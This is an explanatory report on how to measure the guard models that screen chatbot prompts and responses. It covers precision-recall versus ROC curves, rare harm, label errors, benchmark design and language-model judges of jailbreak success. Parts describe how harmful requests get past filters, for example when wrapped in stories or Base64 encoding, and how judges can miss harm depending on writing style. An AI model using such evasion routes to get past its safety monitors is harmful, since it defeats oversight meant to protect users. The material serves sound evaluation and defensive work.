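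Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The relationship between Precision-Recall and ROC curves*, warn against joining points on a precision-recall plot with straight lines. Suppose a detector catches 10 of 100 harmful items with no false alarms at one threshold, and all 100 with 900 false alarms at the next. Precision drops from 100% to 10%, so a straight line would put it at 55% when recall is 55%. But a threshold that caught 55 harmful items would probably also produce about 450 false alarms, for a precision of 11%.

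### Two detectors that look alike on a ROC plot

Suppose two detectors each screen the same one million responses, of which 1,000 are harmful, and each catches 900 of the harmful ones. The first has a false positive rate of 1% and raises 9,990 false alarms, so its precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. The second has a false positive rate of 0.1% and raises 999 false alarms, so its precision is about 47%. On a ROC plot ten centimetres wide, the points for the two detectors are less than a millimetre apart.

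An evaluator can measure recall (R) and the false positive rate (F) on a benchmark and then calculate precision at any other prevalence π as πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

| False positive rate (recall 90%) | Precision on a half-harmful benchmark | Precision at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 47.4% |

If a detector has 99% precision on a balanced benchmark, eleven out of twelve of its alerts may therefore be wrong in use. The calculation assumes that R and F stay the same in the new setting, which is doubtful if the harmful or harmless items there differ in kind from those in the benchmark. It also needs a good estimate of F, which takes thousands of harmless items when F is as low as 0.1%.

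The area under the ROC curve is even less sensitive than the plot to differences at low false positive rates. Thresholds with a false positive rate below 1% lie in the leftmost hundredth of the graph, so two detectors that differ only there can differ by at most 0.01 in area. An operator who handles millions of mostly harmless messages may be able to use only the thresholds in that strip.

### *Reasoning's Razor*

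Developers of guard models such as GuardReasoner had reported that models score better on average when they reason before answering. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this advantage holds when false alarms must be rare. They argue that deployed classifiers often need a false positive rate below 1%, because wrongly blocking even a modest share of harmless queries would drive users away.

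The researchers used two tasks. In safety detection, the model decides whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is unsafe. The nine test sets come from eight public collections, including ToxicChat, HarmBench and BeaverTails. In hallucination detection, the model decides whether a reference text supports an answer. The six test sets include questions about Covid-19 and company finances.

They tested five general-purpose models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1). They also tested three specialised detectors, which were a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters that they trained on GuardReasoner's safety data and two versions of Lynx, a hallucination detector. Each model did its task once with reasoning and once without. To make the reasoning models answer without reasoning, the researchers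 gave them an empty reasoning section.

The score is the probability that the model gave to "Unsafe" rather than "Safe" as its verdict. They measured accuracy at a threshold of 50%, then raised the threshold until at most 1% of the harmless items scored above it and measured recall there. The table gives some of the averages, weighted by test set size.

| Task and model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% false positives with reasoning | Recall without |
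|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, trained Llama 3 8B | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Safety, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |
| Hallucination, Lynx-8B | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Hallucination, K2-Think | 85.7% | 83.1% | 53.3% | 54.4% |

The full results cover 19 combinations of model and task. With reasoning, average accuracy was higher in 16 of them, but average recall at a 1% false positive rate was lower in all 19, by between about one and 26 percentage points. Recall was higher with reasoning on some individual test sets. On the Covid-19 questions, for example, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without.

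With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the trained safety detector missed 86% of harmful items with reasoning and 60% without. At a limit of 0.1%, it missed 96.3% with reasoning and 80.2% without, and at 5% it missed 54.0% and 37.4%. Neither version would be much use against rare harm. At a prevalence of one in 1,000 and a 1% limit, the version without reasoning would still miss 60% of the harmful items, and its precision would be only about 4%.

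Lynx-8B had a higher average ROC area with reasoning (0.876 against 0.843), although its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 11 points lower, so comparing areas alone would hide the loss. The two versions had equal recall somewhere between 3% and 5% false positives, and at 15% recall was 78% with reasoning and 72% without. An operator who can tolerate that many false alarms would do better to let the model reason.

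### Why accuracy and strict recall can part ways

Accuracy at a 50% threshold depends only on which side of the threshold each item's score falls, while recall at a 1% false positive rate depends on how the harmful items rank against the few highest-scoring harmless ones. According to Chegini and colleagues, reasoning moves more items to the correct side but also pushes nearly all scores towards 0 or 1, so the remaining errors have scores as extreme as those of the correct verdicts.

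A hypothetical test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items shows the effect. Without reasoning, a detector scores 740 harmful and 200 harmless items above 50%, for an accuracy of 77%. The scores are well spread, so raising the threshold to 80% leaves 400 harmful items and ten harmless ones, which is 40% recall at a 1% false positive rate. With reasoning, the detector scores 770 harmful and 150 harmless items above 50%, and accuracy rises to 81%. But all 920 of these items now score about 99%, with harmful and harmless ones mixed at random. A threshold high enough to leave only ten harmless items also excludes about 14 out of 15 of the harmful ones, so recall at a 1% false positive rate falls to 5%.

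The researchers support this explanation with the distribution of scores. Most of the trained detector's scores lay below 0.1 or above 0.9 with reasoning, but many lay between 0.3 and 0.7 without it. The researchers also interrupted models after each word of their reasoning and asked for a verdict. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average probability across all false alarms rose in the same way. These increases are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers selected items that the model ended up flagging, so the final probabilities had to be high.

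Mislabelled test items might also explain part of the loss. If a few harmful items are marked harmless, a good detector will give them high scores, and they will be counted as false alarms. The 1% limit allows only a handful of false alarms on a small test set, so a few wrong labels could raise the threshold substantially.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than reading the probabilities. With QwQ-32B and a prompt that asked for this number, average recall at 1% false positives without reasoning was 30.6% using the probabilities and 10.0% using the stated numbers. With reasoning, recall was 16.8% and 15.5%. On several test sets, the stated numbers gave a recall of zero. Models tend to repeat a few round values, and if 3% of harmless items all receive a 95, no threshold can flag only a third of them to give a 1% false positive rate.

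Averaging the scores from the two modes was the most successful remedy. On the Covid-19 questions, it raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, above either mode alone. It was not always best on safety detection, where Qwen2.5-32B's recall was 33.0% with the average and 36.1% without reasoning. When models were told to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain, QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat with reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the mode without reasoning was still better overall.

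### TWGuard and the mix of training data

Two studies from 2026 used data in which harm is less common than in most safety benchmarks. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, adapted Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, to the slang and politics of Taiwan. Of the 18,134 prompts in their data pool, 7.18% are unsafe, which they describe as the natural distribution.

That description is generous. Some of the prompts came from about 21,000 distinct messages to a Taiwanese chatbot, among which screening and human review found 48 unsafe ones (0.23%). Most of the other real unsafe examples were titles from a gossip forum. A language model with its safety training removed wrote another 633, which people then checked. The overall unsafe share of 7.18% is closer to that of ToxicChat, an earlier collection of real conversations, than to the chatbot's 0.23%.

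The researchers compared training on this mix with training on balanced data. They tested all versions on 665 held-out prompts, 20% of them unsafe. The published rates imply the following counts.

| Training data | Missed, of 133 unsafe prompts | False alarms, of 532 safe prompts | F1 | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,267 prompts, 7.18% unsafe | 8 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| 2,336 prompts, half unsafe | 5 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.950 |
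| 1,078 prompts, half unsafe, none machine-written | 3 | 9 | 0.956 | 0.952 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The version with the best F1 and the best precision-recall area also has the highest miss rate, 6.0% compared with 3.8% and 2.3% for the other two. Chu and colleagues prefer it because false alarms had caused them more trouble in practice. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing safe and unsafe training prompts. The first two versions were trained on the same number of unsafe prompts, about 1,170, but the first was also trained on about 14,000 more safe ones. The differences in results amount to only a few prompts, so they could easily be due to chance.

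TWGuard raised one false alarm on 532 safe examples, a false positive rate of about 0.2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.9%. At the chatbot's apparent prevalence of 0.23%, TWGuard's precision would be about 53% at the measured rate and 20% at the upper bound. Its published precision of 99.2% was measured on a test set that is one-fifth unsafe.

Adapting the model still clearly helped. The original Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts, many of them insults or sexual remarks phrased as casual questions in the style of the gossip forum. Adaptation raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.654 to 0.970. The researchers calculated both areas by drawing straight lines between the points, a shortcut Davis and Goadrich warn against, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

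### When a near-random score is not near-random

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor could recognise a harmful response before the model had finished writing it. They gave 6,000 prompts, about half of them malicious, to seven open-weight models and collected 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. Only 1,535 pairs (3.66%) were harmful, because the models mostly refused or answered safely. This share also depends on the choice of prompts and does not describe ordinary use.

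Because so few pairs were harmful, Mishra and colleagues reported the area under the precision-recall curve rather than the ROC curve. They trained five classifiers on these data, which reached areas between 0.65 and 0.89 when given the whole response. Llama Guard 3 was the best at 0.885, with a recall of 87.6% and a precision of 74.9%. Given only the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their final areas, so a monitor could plausibly stop many harmful answers early. They did not run such a monitor end to end or measure how much harmful text would get through before it stopped a response.

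Llama Guard's figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%, which makes it almost the same as the first detector in the worked example. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, its precision would drop from 75% to about 7.5%.

When Llama Guard was given only the prompt, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.052, close to the random baseline of 0.036. Yet at the threshold the researchers chose, it caught 85% of the harmful pairs and wrongly flagged about 41% of the harmless ones. A random detector with the same recall would have flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard therefore did clearly better than chance, but it could not pick out a group in which harm was common, because most malicious prompts received safe answers. A detector with a precision-recall area near the baseline can still be useful as a first filter before a more resource-intensive check.

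### The argument over which curve to use

Davis and Goadrich argue that precision-recall curves are more informative than ROC curves when one class is much larger than the other. They also proved that one detector's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere on the ROC plot if and only if the same is true on the precision-recall plot. If the curves cross, as they did for Lynx-8B, the detector with the larger area under the ROC curve may have the smaller area under the precision-recall curve.

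In a 20-item example from Saito and Rehmsmeier, a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% has a precision of 60% when ten items are positive and 33% when five are. Its position on the ROC plot is the same in both cases. They consider ROC plots visually deceptive because a viewer sees a low false positive rate and forgets how many negatives it applies to. They add that precision-recall plots accurately predict future performance, but this is only true if the future prevalence matches that of the test set.

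Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that the complaint misinterprets the difference between the two plots. They use simulations and a real case to argue that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance. A curve that stays the same when someone adds more harmless items of the same kind is useful for comparing test sets that differ only in their proportion of harmful items.

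The most detailed objection concerns the areas under the two curves and comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that swapping a harmful item with the harmless item ranked just above it raises the ROC area by the same amount wherever the swap takes place, but raises the precision-recall area more when the items' scores are higher. In the ten-item example, moving the top harmful response from second place to first raises the precision-recall area from 0.45 to 0.70, while moving the other harmful response from fifth to fourth raises it only to 0.50. Either change raises the ROC area from 0.75 to 0.81.

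A detector is most likely to miss harmful items that it scores low, and correcting those mistakes raises the area under the precision-recall curve the least. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the ROC curve where misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, and the precision-recall area where false alarms are the bigger problem. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the precision-recall area better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and many of the rest cited Davis and Goadrich, who had argued for the precision-recall curve but not for the area under it.

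They also warn that precision-recall area can favor groups with higher base rates. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, choosing improvements by this area mainly helped the first group, and in one version the ranking within the second group got worse. The effect was milder and less consistent on four real datasets, where the groups' rates were closer together. If harm is more common in political conversations than in those about chemistry, a developer who selects a detector by precision-recall area may improve detection in political conversations and neglect chemistry.

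The recommendation to use the ROC area when misses are serious makes sense only if the operator can use a low threshold. Doctors who screen for cancer often can, because they may accept many false alarms to find one more tumour. A chatbot company with millions of harmless conversations a day usually can't, even though a missed harm may be just as serious. Harmful items far down the ranking will get through whichever detector the company picks, yet moving them up a little raises the ROC area as much as the same move near the top. Neither area is a good guide for this use. A more direct measure is recall at the highest false positive rate the operator will accept, as Chegini and colleagues report it.

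### What each curve can answer

A ROC curve shows what share of harmful outputs a detector misses at each false positive rate, and it doesn't depend on prevalence. When harm is rare, the false positive axis needs a logarithmic scale, or a table of recall at false positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and lower, so that readers can see the usable thresholds. A precision-recall curve shows what share of the outputs a detector flags are harmful, which a company needs to know before it hires reviewers or blocks users. This curve holds only for the prevalence in the test set, so precision has to be recalculated for any other prevalence.

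Higher precision does not mean fewer misses. The two detectors with precisions of 8% and 47% both miss 100 of the 1,000 harmful responses.

The two curves also cannot reveal harmful items that the people or models labelling the data missed. If the labellers had missed another 500 harmful responses in the worked example, and the detectors had also given those responses low scores, the true miss rate would be 600 out of 1,500, or 40% instead of 10%. Both curves would still show a recall of 90%. TWGuard's safe examples came from prompts that two automated moderation tools had scored low, apparently without a human check, so its data could include unsafe prompts that both tools missed.

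## Public benchmarks of guard models: how test data, labels and thresholds change the miss rate

GPT-OSS Safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI, missed 75% of the harmful items in one 2026 benchmark and at most 23% in another. Both figures may be right, because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of text. Public benchmarks let outsiders compare guard models on the same items, but each benchmark's builders choose which harms to include, what kind of text to test, how to label it and where to set the thresholds. Any of these choices can change a miss rate by tens of percentage points.

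### Fourteen models on 79,331 items

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 open models with 110 million to 20 billion parameters. They combined four existing datasets and kept the items that fit one of eight categories of harm, from violence to profanity.

| Dataset | Items kept | Harmful items | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 67,521 | 31,583 | Automatic toxicity score above 0.5 |
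| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 11,553 | Human annotators |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 154 | All harmful by design |
| HarmBench | 103 | 103 | All harmful by design |
| Total | 79,331 | 43,393 (54.7%) | |

Harsh and colleagues ranked the models by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. Qwen Guard came first with 83.97%, and MetaHateBERT, a hate speech classifier, came last with 15.79%. The table gives the miss rates of eight models. The false positive rates in the last column follow from the published recall and precision.

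| Model | All harmful items | Violence | Suicide and self-harm | Harassment | Profanity | Threats | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 16.0% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 27.4% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 22.8% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 24.2% | 15.1% | 38.8% | 31% |
| MD-Judge | 29.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 42.8% | 56.9% | 32.4% | 31% |
| EthicalEye | 39.7% | 81.4% | 58.4% | 10.5% | 7.7% | 55.8% | 36% |
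| ShieldGemma | 54.5% | 30.3% | 4.0% | 83.5% | 85.6% | 65.7% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.7% | 19.3% | 18.5% | 81.4% | 87.9% | 79.5% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 75.1% | 63.5% | 38.7% | 77.1% | 91.4% | 88.6% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 84.2% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 79.4% | 91.5% | 10% |

The model with the highest recall flagged almost half of the safe items. At that rate, it would raise about 4.6 million false alarms a day on the chatbot with 10 million daily responses, though ordinary conversation is probably easier to recognise as harmless than the safe items in this test. Ranking by recall alone also put PoliteGuard, which detects impolite text, in ninth place, ahead of Llama Guard 4 and four other models. PoliteGuard did little better than chance, catching 59% of the harmful items and flagging 54% of the safe ones.

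### Requests, toxic text and whole exchanges

The four datasets probably don't measure the same thing. HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain requests that a chatbot should refuse. RealToxicityPrompts contains text passages with continuations, labeled by toxicity. BeaverTails consists of prompts paired with responses, as described in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), whose benchmark draws on the same dataset.

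Harsh and colleagues say they tested only prompts. If the guards received only the question from each BeaverTails pair, an innocent question that drew a harmful answer would count as harmful, and a guard that reasonably let it through would be scored as missing it. RealToxicityPrompts has a similar problem because the label depends on the average of the prompt and continuation scores. A prompt that scores 0.2, followed by a continuation that scores 0.9, averages 0.55 and counts as harmful, but a guard given only the prompt could not detect the harmful continuation.

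Offensive text is also different from a dangerous request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on its own guard model, leaves out a toxicity benchmark for this reason. A user who swears at a chatbot has not asked it to do anything harmful, so HaloGuard is designed to let the message pass. The 14-model comparison could count the same decision as a miss.

RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the harmful items in that comparison, so the pooled miss rate mostly measures agreement with an automatic toxicity scorer. GPT-OSS Safeguard caught 81% of the harmful items from HarmBench and 83% from StrongREJECT, but only 36% from BeaverTails and 20% from RealToxicityPrompts. The pooled miss rate is 75%, but it would be 45% if the four datasets had equal weight.

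*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the much better result for the same model. Its harmful prompts are requests in nine risk categories, many of them disguised. GPT-OSS Safeguard reached an F1 of 87.0% on the prompts, which requires a recall of at least 77% because precision cannot exceed 100%. Three language models set the labels by majority vote, and they may share some of a guard model's blind spots.

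Wu and colleagues also compared how well 18 guards classify prompts, the reasoning that four other models wrote in reply, and those models' final responses. The average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final responses and 66.3% on reasoning. WildGuard dropped from 86.4% on prompts to 59.6% on reasoning. Harmful items made up 57% of the prompts but only about 45% of the other texts. If error rates stayed the same, that difference would lower F1 by about two points for a guard with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Most of the drop therefore reflects harder decisions, and a miss rate measured on prompts is probably too optimistic for a guard that screens what a model writes.

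### How averages hide severe harms

EthicalEye has a lower pooled miss rate than ShieldGemma, 40% compared with 55%. But EthicalEye missed 101 of the 173 items on suicide and self-harm, while ShieldGemma missed seven. EthicalEye also missed 81% of the violent items, compared with 30% for ShieldGemma. Its pooled rate is lower because it is good at detecting harassment and profanity.

With all eight categories weighted equally, the average miss rate is 46% for EthicalEye and 48% for ShieldGemma. Leaving out harassment and profanity reverses the ranking, with EthicalEye at 58% and ShieldGemma at 36%. A developer who wants to filter rude comments and a developer who runs a chatbot for teenagers would therefore reasonably choose different models.

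Suicide and self-harm items make up 0.4% of the harmful items. Qwen Guard missed four of these 173 items. If it had missed all 173, its pooled miss rate would have risen from 16.0% to 16.4%, which few readers would notice.

Qwen Guard missed 70 of StrongREJECT's 154 harmful requests, or 45%, while Nemotron Safety, WildGuard and MD-Judge caught every one. Catching all 70 would have lowered Qwen Guard's pooled miss rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

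Averaging miss rates over categories gives small categories more weight, but it can still hide a failure in one of them. A guard that misses 5% in seven categories and 60% in the eighth has an average miss rate of about 12%. The average also gives an estimate from 173 items as much weight as one from thousands. A buyer needs the miss rate for each severe category and the number of test items used to estimate it.

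A guard model's recall on a benchmark doesn't cover harms that the benchmark leaves out. Harsh and colleagues classed cybercrime, terrorism and weapons as security matters and removed them, so Qwen Guard's recall of 84% is no direct evidence of how it handles a request for help with a bomb.

### Plain and disguised requests

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, included weapons in a benchmark called BELLS. It has 330 plain harmful prompts, about 30 in each of eleven categories, plus 330 benign and 330 borderline ones. The researchers also made more than 5,000 disguised versions, for example by embedding a request in a story or encoding it in Base64, which writes data as letters and digits.

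In early 2025 the paper tested five specialised products and six general-purpose models, since superseded. It simply asked each general model to output 0 for a benign prompt or 1 for a harmful one. The table shows some of the results. The paper's own summary table appears to have the columns for plain and disguised prompts swapped, so the figures here follow its text and its results by category.

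| System | Plain harmful prompts missed | Disguised harmful prompts missed | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.4% | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23.6% | 39.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | 13.8% | 20.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | 33.5% | 22.2% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 99.8% | 20.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 95.1% | 45.5% | 0.6% |

LLM Guard missed about a fifth of the disguised requests but almost every plain one. According to Mariaccia and colleagues, such products recognise the patterns of known attacks rather than harmful content. LLM Guard would therefore look quite good on a benchmark of only disguised prompts and useless on one of only plain prompts. The researchers defend testing on both kinds because a real filter has to deal with both, though testing an attack detector on plain requests is arguably unfair.

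The 20% is a weighted average in which stories count for 70%, encoded text for 19% and attacks refined by another model for 11%. A filter that caught every prompt except the encoded ones would miss only 19% on this measure, even though an attacker could get past it every time by using an encoding. LLM Guard did fail on simple encodings.

The overall BELLS score obscures misses even more, because half of it comes from avoiding false alarms on benign prompts. A filter that flags nothing therefore scores 0.50. LLM Guard scored 0.70 despite missing 99.8% of plain harmful requests.

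GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.93, although it had helped label the prompts, which may have given it an advantage. It missed 70% of the harmful requests for expert advice and none of the roughly 30 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By the exact bound for 30 examples, its true miss rate on the weapons requests could still be as high as 9.5%.

BELLS seems to favour general models over specialised filters, but Hu's results are more mixed. In Hu's tests, four specialised guards raised fewer false alarms than the average of six general models. One of them, WildGuard, also missed a smaller share of harmful content (11% against 18%), although its training data overlapped with one of the test sets. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50%. The terms "general" and "specialised" also cover different systems in the two studies. BELLS compares large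 commercial models with products that mostly look for attacks, while Hu compares smaller open models with guards trained to recognise harmful content.

### Thresholds and borderline items

Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark contains about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven datasets. Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% of the harmful items and flagged 85% of the benign ones, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% and flagged 10%. Accuracy was 54% for Llama and 68% for OLMo, but accuracy doesn't distinguish missed harmful items from flagged benign ones.

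Part of the difference between such models comes from how readily each one flags an item, which can depend on trivial details. Hu asked the models to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to let it pass, then swapped the letters. After the swap, OLMo's miss rate on a set of moral judgments fell from 80% to 2%, and its false positive rate rose from 3% to 73%.

The total harm from each type of error also depends on prevalence. Hu calculates that OLMo would have the lowest weighted error of the general models when at most 5% of items are harmful and both types of error count equally. But the comparison leaves out using no filter. At 1% prevalence, OLMo would wrongly flag about 970 of every 10,000 items and catch 46 harmful ones. It would be better than no filter only if a miss counted at least 21 times as much as a false alarm.

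A benchmark can test every guard at its default setting or adjust each threshold to give the same false positive rate. Default settings show how a product behaves as supplied, but a model can then lead on recall just by flagging more. Matching the false positive rates gives a fairer comparison of how well models separate harmful from harmless items. But tuning thresholds on the test items tends to make the reported miss rate too low for new items. Astroware sets a separate threshold for each of HaloGuard's labels on held-out data, which avoids that problem as long as those data resemble real use.

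Qwen Guard's miss rate depends heavily on how its "controversial" verdict is counted. The model labels items "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, which gave it a miss rate of 16% and first place. Counting it as safe would have raised the miss rate to 53% and dropped the model to tenth. It would also have cut the false positive rate from 46% to about 7%, almost the same as GPT-OSS Safeguard's. At that rate, Qwen Guard still catches 47% of the harmful items and GPT-OSS Safeguard catches 25%, so the threshold alone does not explain Qwen Guard's lead over that model.

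The benchmark's own labels have a threshold too. Harsh and colleagues tried several cut-offs for the toxicity score, without changing the guards' verdicts.

| Toxicity score needed to count as harmful | Share of all items that are harmful | Qwen Guard's miss rate | Qwen Guard's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 90.6% | 28.8% | 96.5% |
| Above 0.5 | 54.7% | 16.0% | 68.8% |
| Above 0.7 | 24.4% | 7.7% | 33.8% |

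Qwen Guard flags the same 53,000 or so items in every row. A stricter definition of harm removes mildly toxic text from the harmful class, which eliminates most of the misses. The stricter definition also gives the other three datasets more weight, but the miss rate still falls on RealToxicityPrompts alone, where the published figures imply rates of about 33%, 20% and 11%.

More than half of the items from RealToxicityPrompts score between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the cut-off of 0.5. Of the items labelled safe, 79% score between 0.3 and 0.5. Many of Qwen Guard's false alarms may therefore be on text that a moderator would find somewhat offensive. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe the same smooth spread in medicine.

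BELLS instead leaves its 330 borderline prompts out of the score. Hu similarly drops items with mid-range toxicity ratings from one of the seven datasets. Removing unclear cases makes the labels more reliable, but it usually lowers the measured miss rate, and real users will still send such messages.

### Label errors when harm is rare

Suppose a test set has 10,000 items, of which 100 are truly harmful, and a detector misses five of them, for a miss rate of 5%. The labelers' only errors are marking 1% of the 9,900 harmless items as harmful, which adds 99 items to the harmful class. If the detector correctly lets all 99 pass, the evaluator counts 104 misses among 199 items labeled harmful, for an apparent miss rate of 52%.

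The same detector and the same rate of labelling error do much less damage when harm is common.

| True share of harmful items | Real misses | Harmless items labelled harmful | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 of 5,000 | 50 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 50 of 1,000 | 90 | 12.8% |
| 1% | 5 of 100 | 99 | 52.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 of 10, on average | about 100 | about 91% |

A detector that makes the same mistakes as the labellers will have a lower apparent miss rate. If it flagged all 99 mislabelled items, the evaluator would count them as successes, and the apparent miss rate would be five out of 199, or 2.5%. This could happen when a developer trains a guard on data from the same annotators who labelled the test.

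Labellers can also mark harmful items as safe, which hides real misses. Suppose they overlook 20 of 100 harmful items because the harm is subtle. The detector misses 15 of those 20 and five of the other 80, so its true miss rate is 20%. The evaluator sees only the five misses among the 80 items labelled harmful and reports a miss rate of about 6%. The evaluator also counts the five subtle harms that the detector caught as false alarms.

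### Astroware's audit of its own misses

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes Astroware's review of 1,420 errors that its guard made on English benchmarks. The reviewers compared each error with the company's "constitution", the written policy from which it had also generated the training data. They judged 77% of the apparent false negatives to be mislabelled, but only 3% of the apparent false positives. Correcting these labels reduced the miss rate of the smaller version of the guard from 9.5% to 3.1%.

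Some of the examples are convincing, such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination", which the benchmarks had labelled as harmful. The 77% is also less surprising than it sounds. With a miss rate of 9.5%, it would require only about 7% of all the harmful labels to be wrong, because the guard catches most of the correctly labelled items and they never reach the review.

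The corrected miss rate of 3.1% is harder to accept. The reviewers checked 74% of the apparent misses in the latest round of testing. If they reclassified 77% of those, the miss rate should fall only to about 4.3%, although averaging across benchmarks could explain some of the gap. The report also gives two different uncorrected miss rates for the larger version of the guard, 7.7% in one place and 9.6% in another.

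Astroware has an interest in the result, since every false negative it relabels as safe makes its product look better. The reviewers may have been honest, but they applied a policy that had been used to train the guard, so they were likely to agree with the guard's verdict in disputed cases. For example, the benchmark labels a Spanish query about how to "stalk" a Facebook photo as harmful, while Astroware considers it safe because looking at public photos is legal. Another company might reasonably disagree. The account of the audit doesn't identify the reviewers or mention that anyone hid the guard's verdicts from them.

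Astroware calls the corrected figures conservative because unreviewed errors still count against the guard. But it reviewed only cases where the guard and the benchmark disagreed, so the audit could not find any harmful prompts that both had labeled safe.

Correcting wrong labels could change a guard's miss rate substantially. In a hypothetical test, a guard misses 95 of 1,000 prompts labelled harmful, a miss rate of 9.5%. Reviewers decide that 73 of the 95 are harmless, which lowers the rate to 22 out of 927, or 2.4%. The guard also passes 957 prompts labelled safe. If 2% of those are harmful, it has missed another 19, and its miss rate rises to 41 out of 946, or 4.3%.

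To find such cases, independent reviewers would need to relabel a random sample of all items, including those on which the guard and the benchmark agree. They should work from a policy fixed in advance and see neither the original label nor the guard's verdict. Every model in the comparison should be rescored with the corrected labels. Astroware corrected only its own guard's results, although its competitors had presumably lost points on some of the same faulty labels.

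In a similar small-scale test, Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 150 items, half of them harmful, without seeing the existing labels. The models agreed closely with the labels for five of the six datasets, but disagreed on roughly four or five of the 25 items from the sixth, Aegis. Astroware uses Aegis as one of its seven benchmarks, so this result gives some independent support to its complaint about label quality. However, a sample of 25 is far too small to correct a miss rate, and language models can overlook the same subtle harms that guard models miss.

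## Language models as safety judges: when the measuring instrument misses harm

The benchmarks of guard models counted each missed harm as an error by the guard. Evaluators also use guard models to test other models, and a missed harm then makes the tested model look safer. The tested model answers a set of prompts, a judge labels each answer harmful or safe, and the evaluator publishes the share labelled harmful. The judge may be a guard model or a general-purpose language model with written instructions. If the prompts are jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, evaluators usually call this share an attack success rate.

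### How judge errors change a published rate

The published rate includes the harmful answers that the judge caught and the safe answers that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × judge recall + (1 − true rate) × judge false positive rate

Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm. Model A gives harmful answers 4% of the time, and the judge misses 10% of them, so the evaluator reports 3.6%. Model B gives harmful answers 6% of the time, but the judge misses half of them because of B's writing style, so the evaluator reports 3.0%. Model B looks safer although it gives harmful answers 1.5 times as often. With these true rates, the order reverses whenever the judge's recall (the share of harmful answers it catches) on B is less than two-thirds of its recall on A. Testing on more prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

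A judge with the same error rates on both models would still rank them correctly by how often they produce harmful outputs, as long as its recall was higher than its false positive rate. But the measured gap between them would shrink to the true gap multiplied by the difference between recall and false positive rate. With 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, a true gap of 2 percentage points would be measured as 1.6.

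The judge's errors distort ratios between models more. If the same judge scores one model that is harmful 2% of the time and another that is harmful 10% of the time, the published rates are 11.6% and 18%. The fivefold difference shrinks to a factor of about 1.6 because false alarms make up 9.8 of the first model's 11.6 percentage points.

Some judges miss almost all safety failures. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of how well judges assess the psychological safety of chatbots, tested seven open models as judges with identical instructions. Three of them gave nearly everything a high score and caught between 0% and 2% of the safety failures, so almost any chatbot would appear safe if one of them judged it.

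### Changing only the style of an answer

Model B's style is invented, but style does affect real judges. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. The answers came from a set for comparing judges in JailbreakBench, a collection of jailbreak tests. Another language model then rewrote every answer as a bulleted list, as formal news or as a story. A human annotator relabelled the rewritten answers and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful they were.

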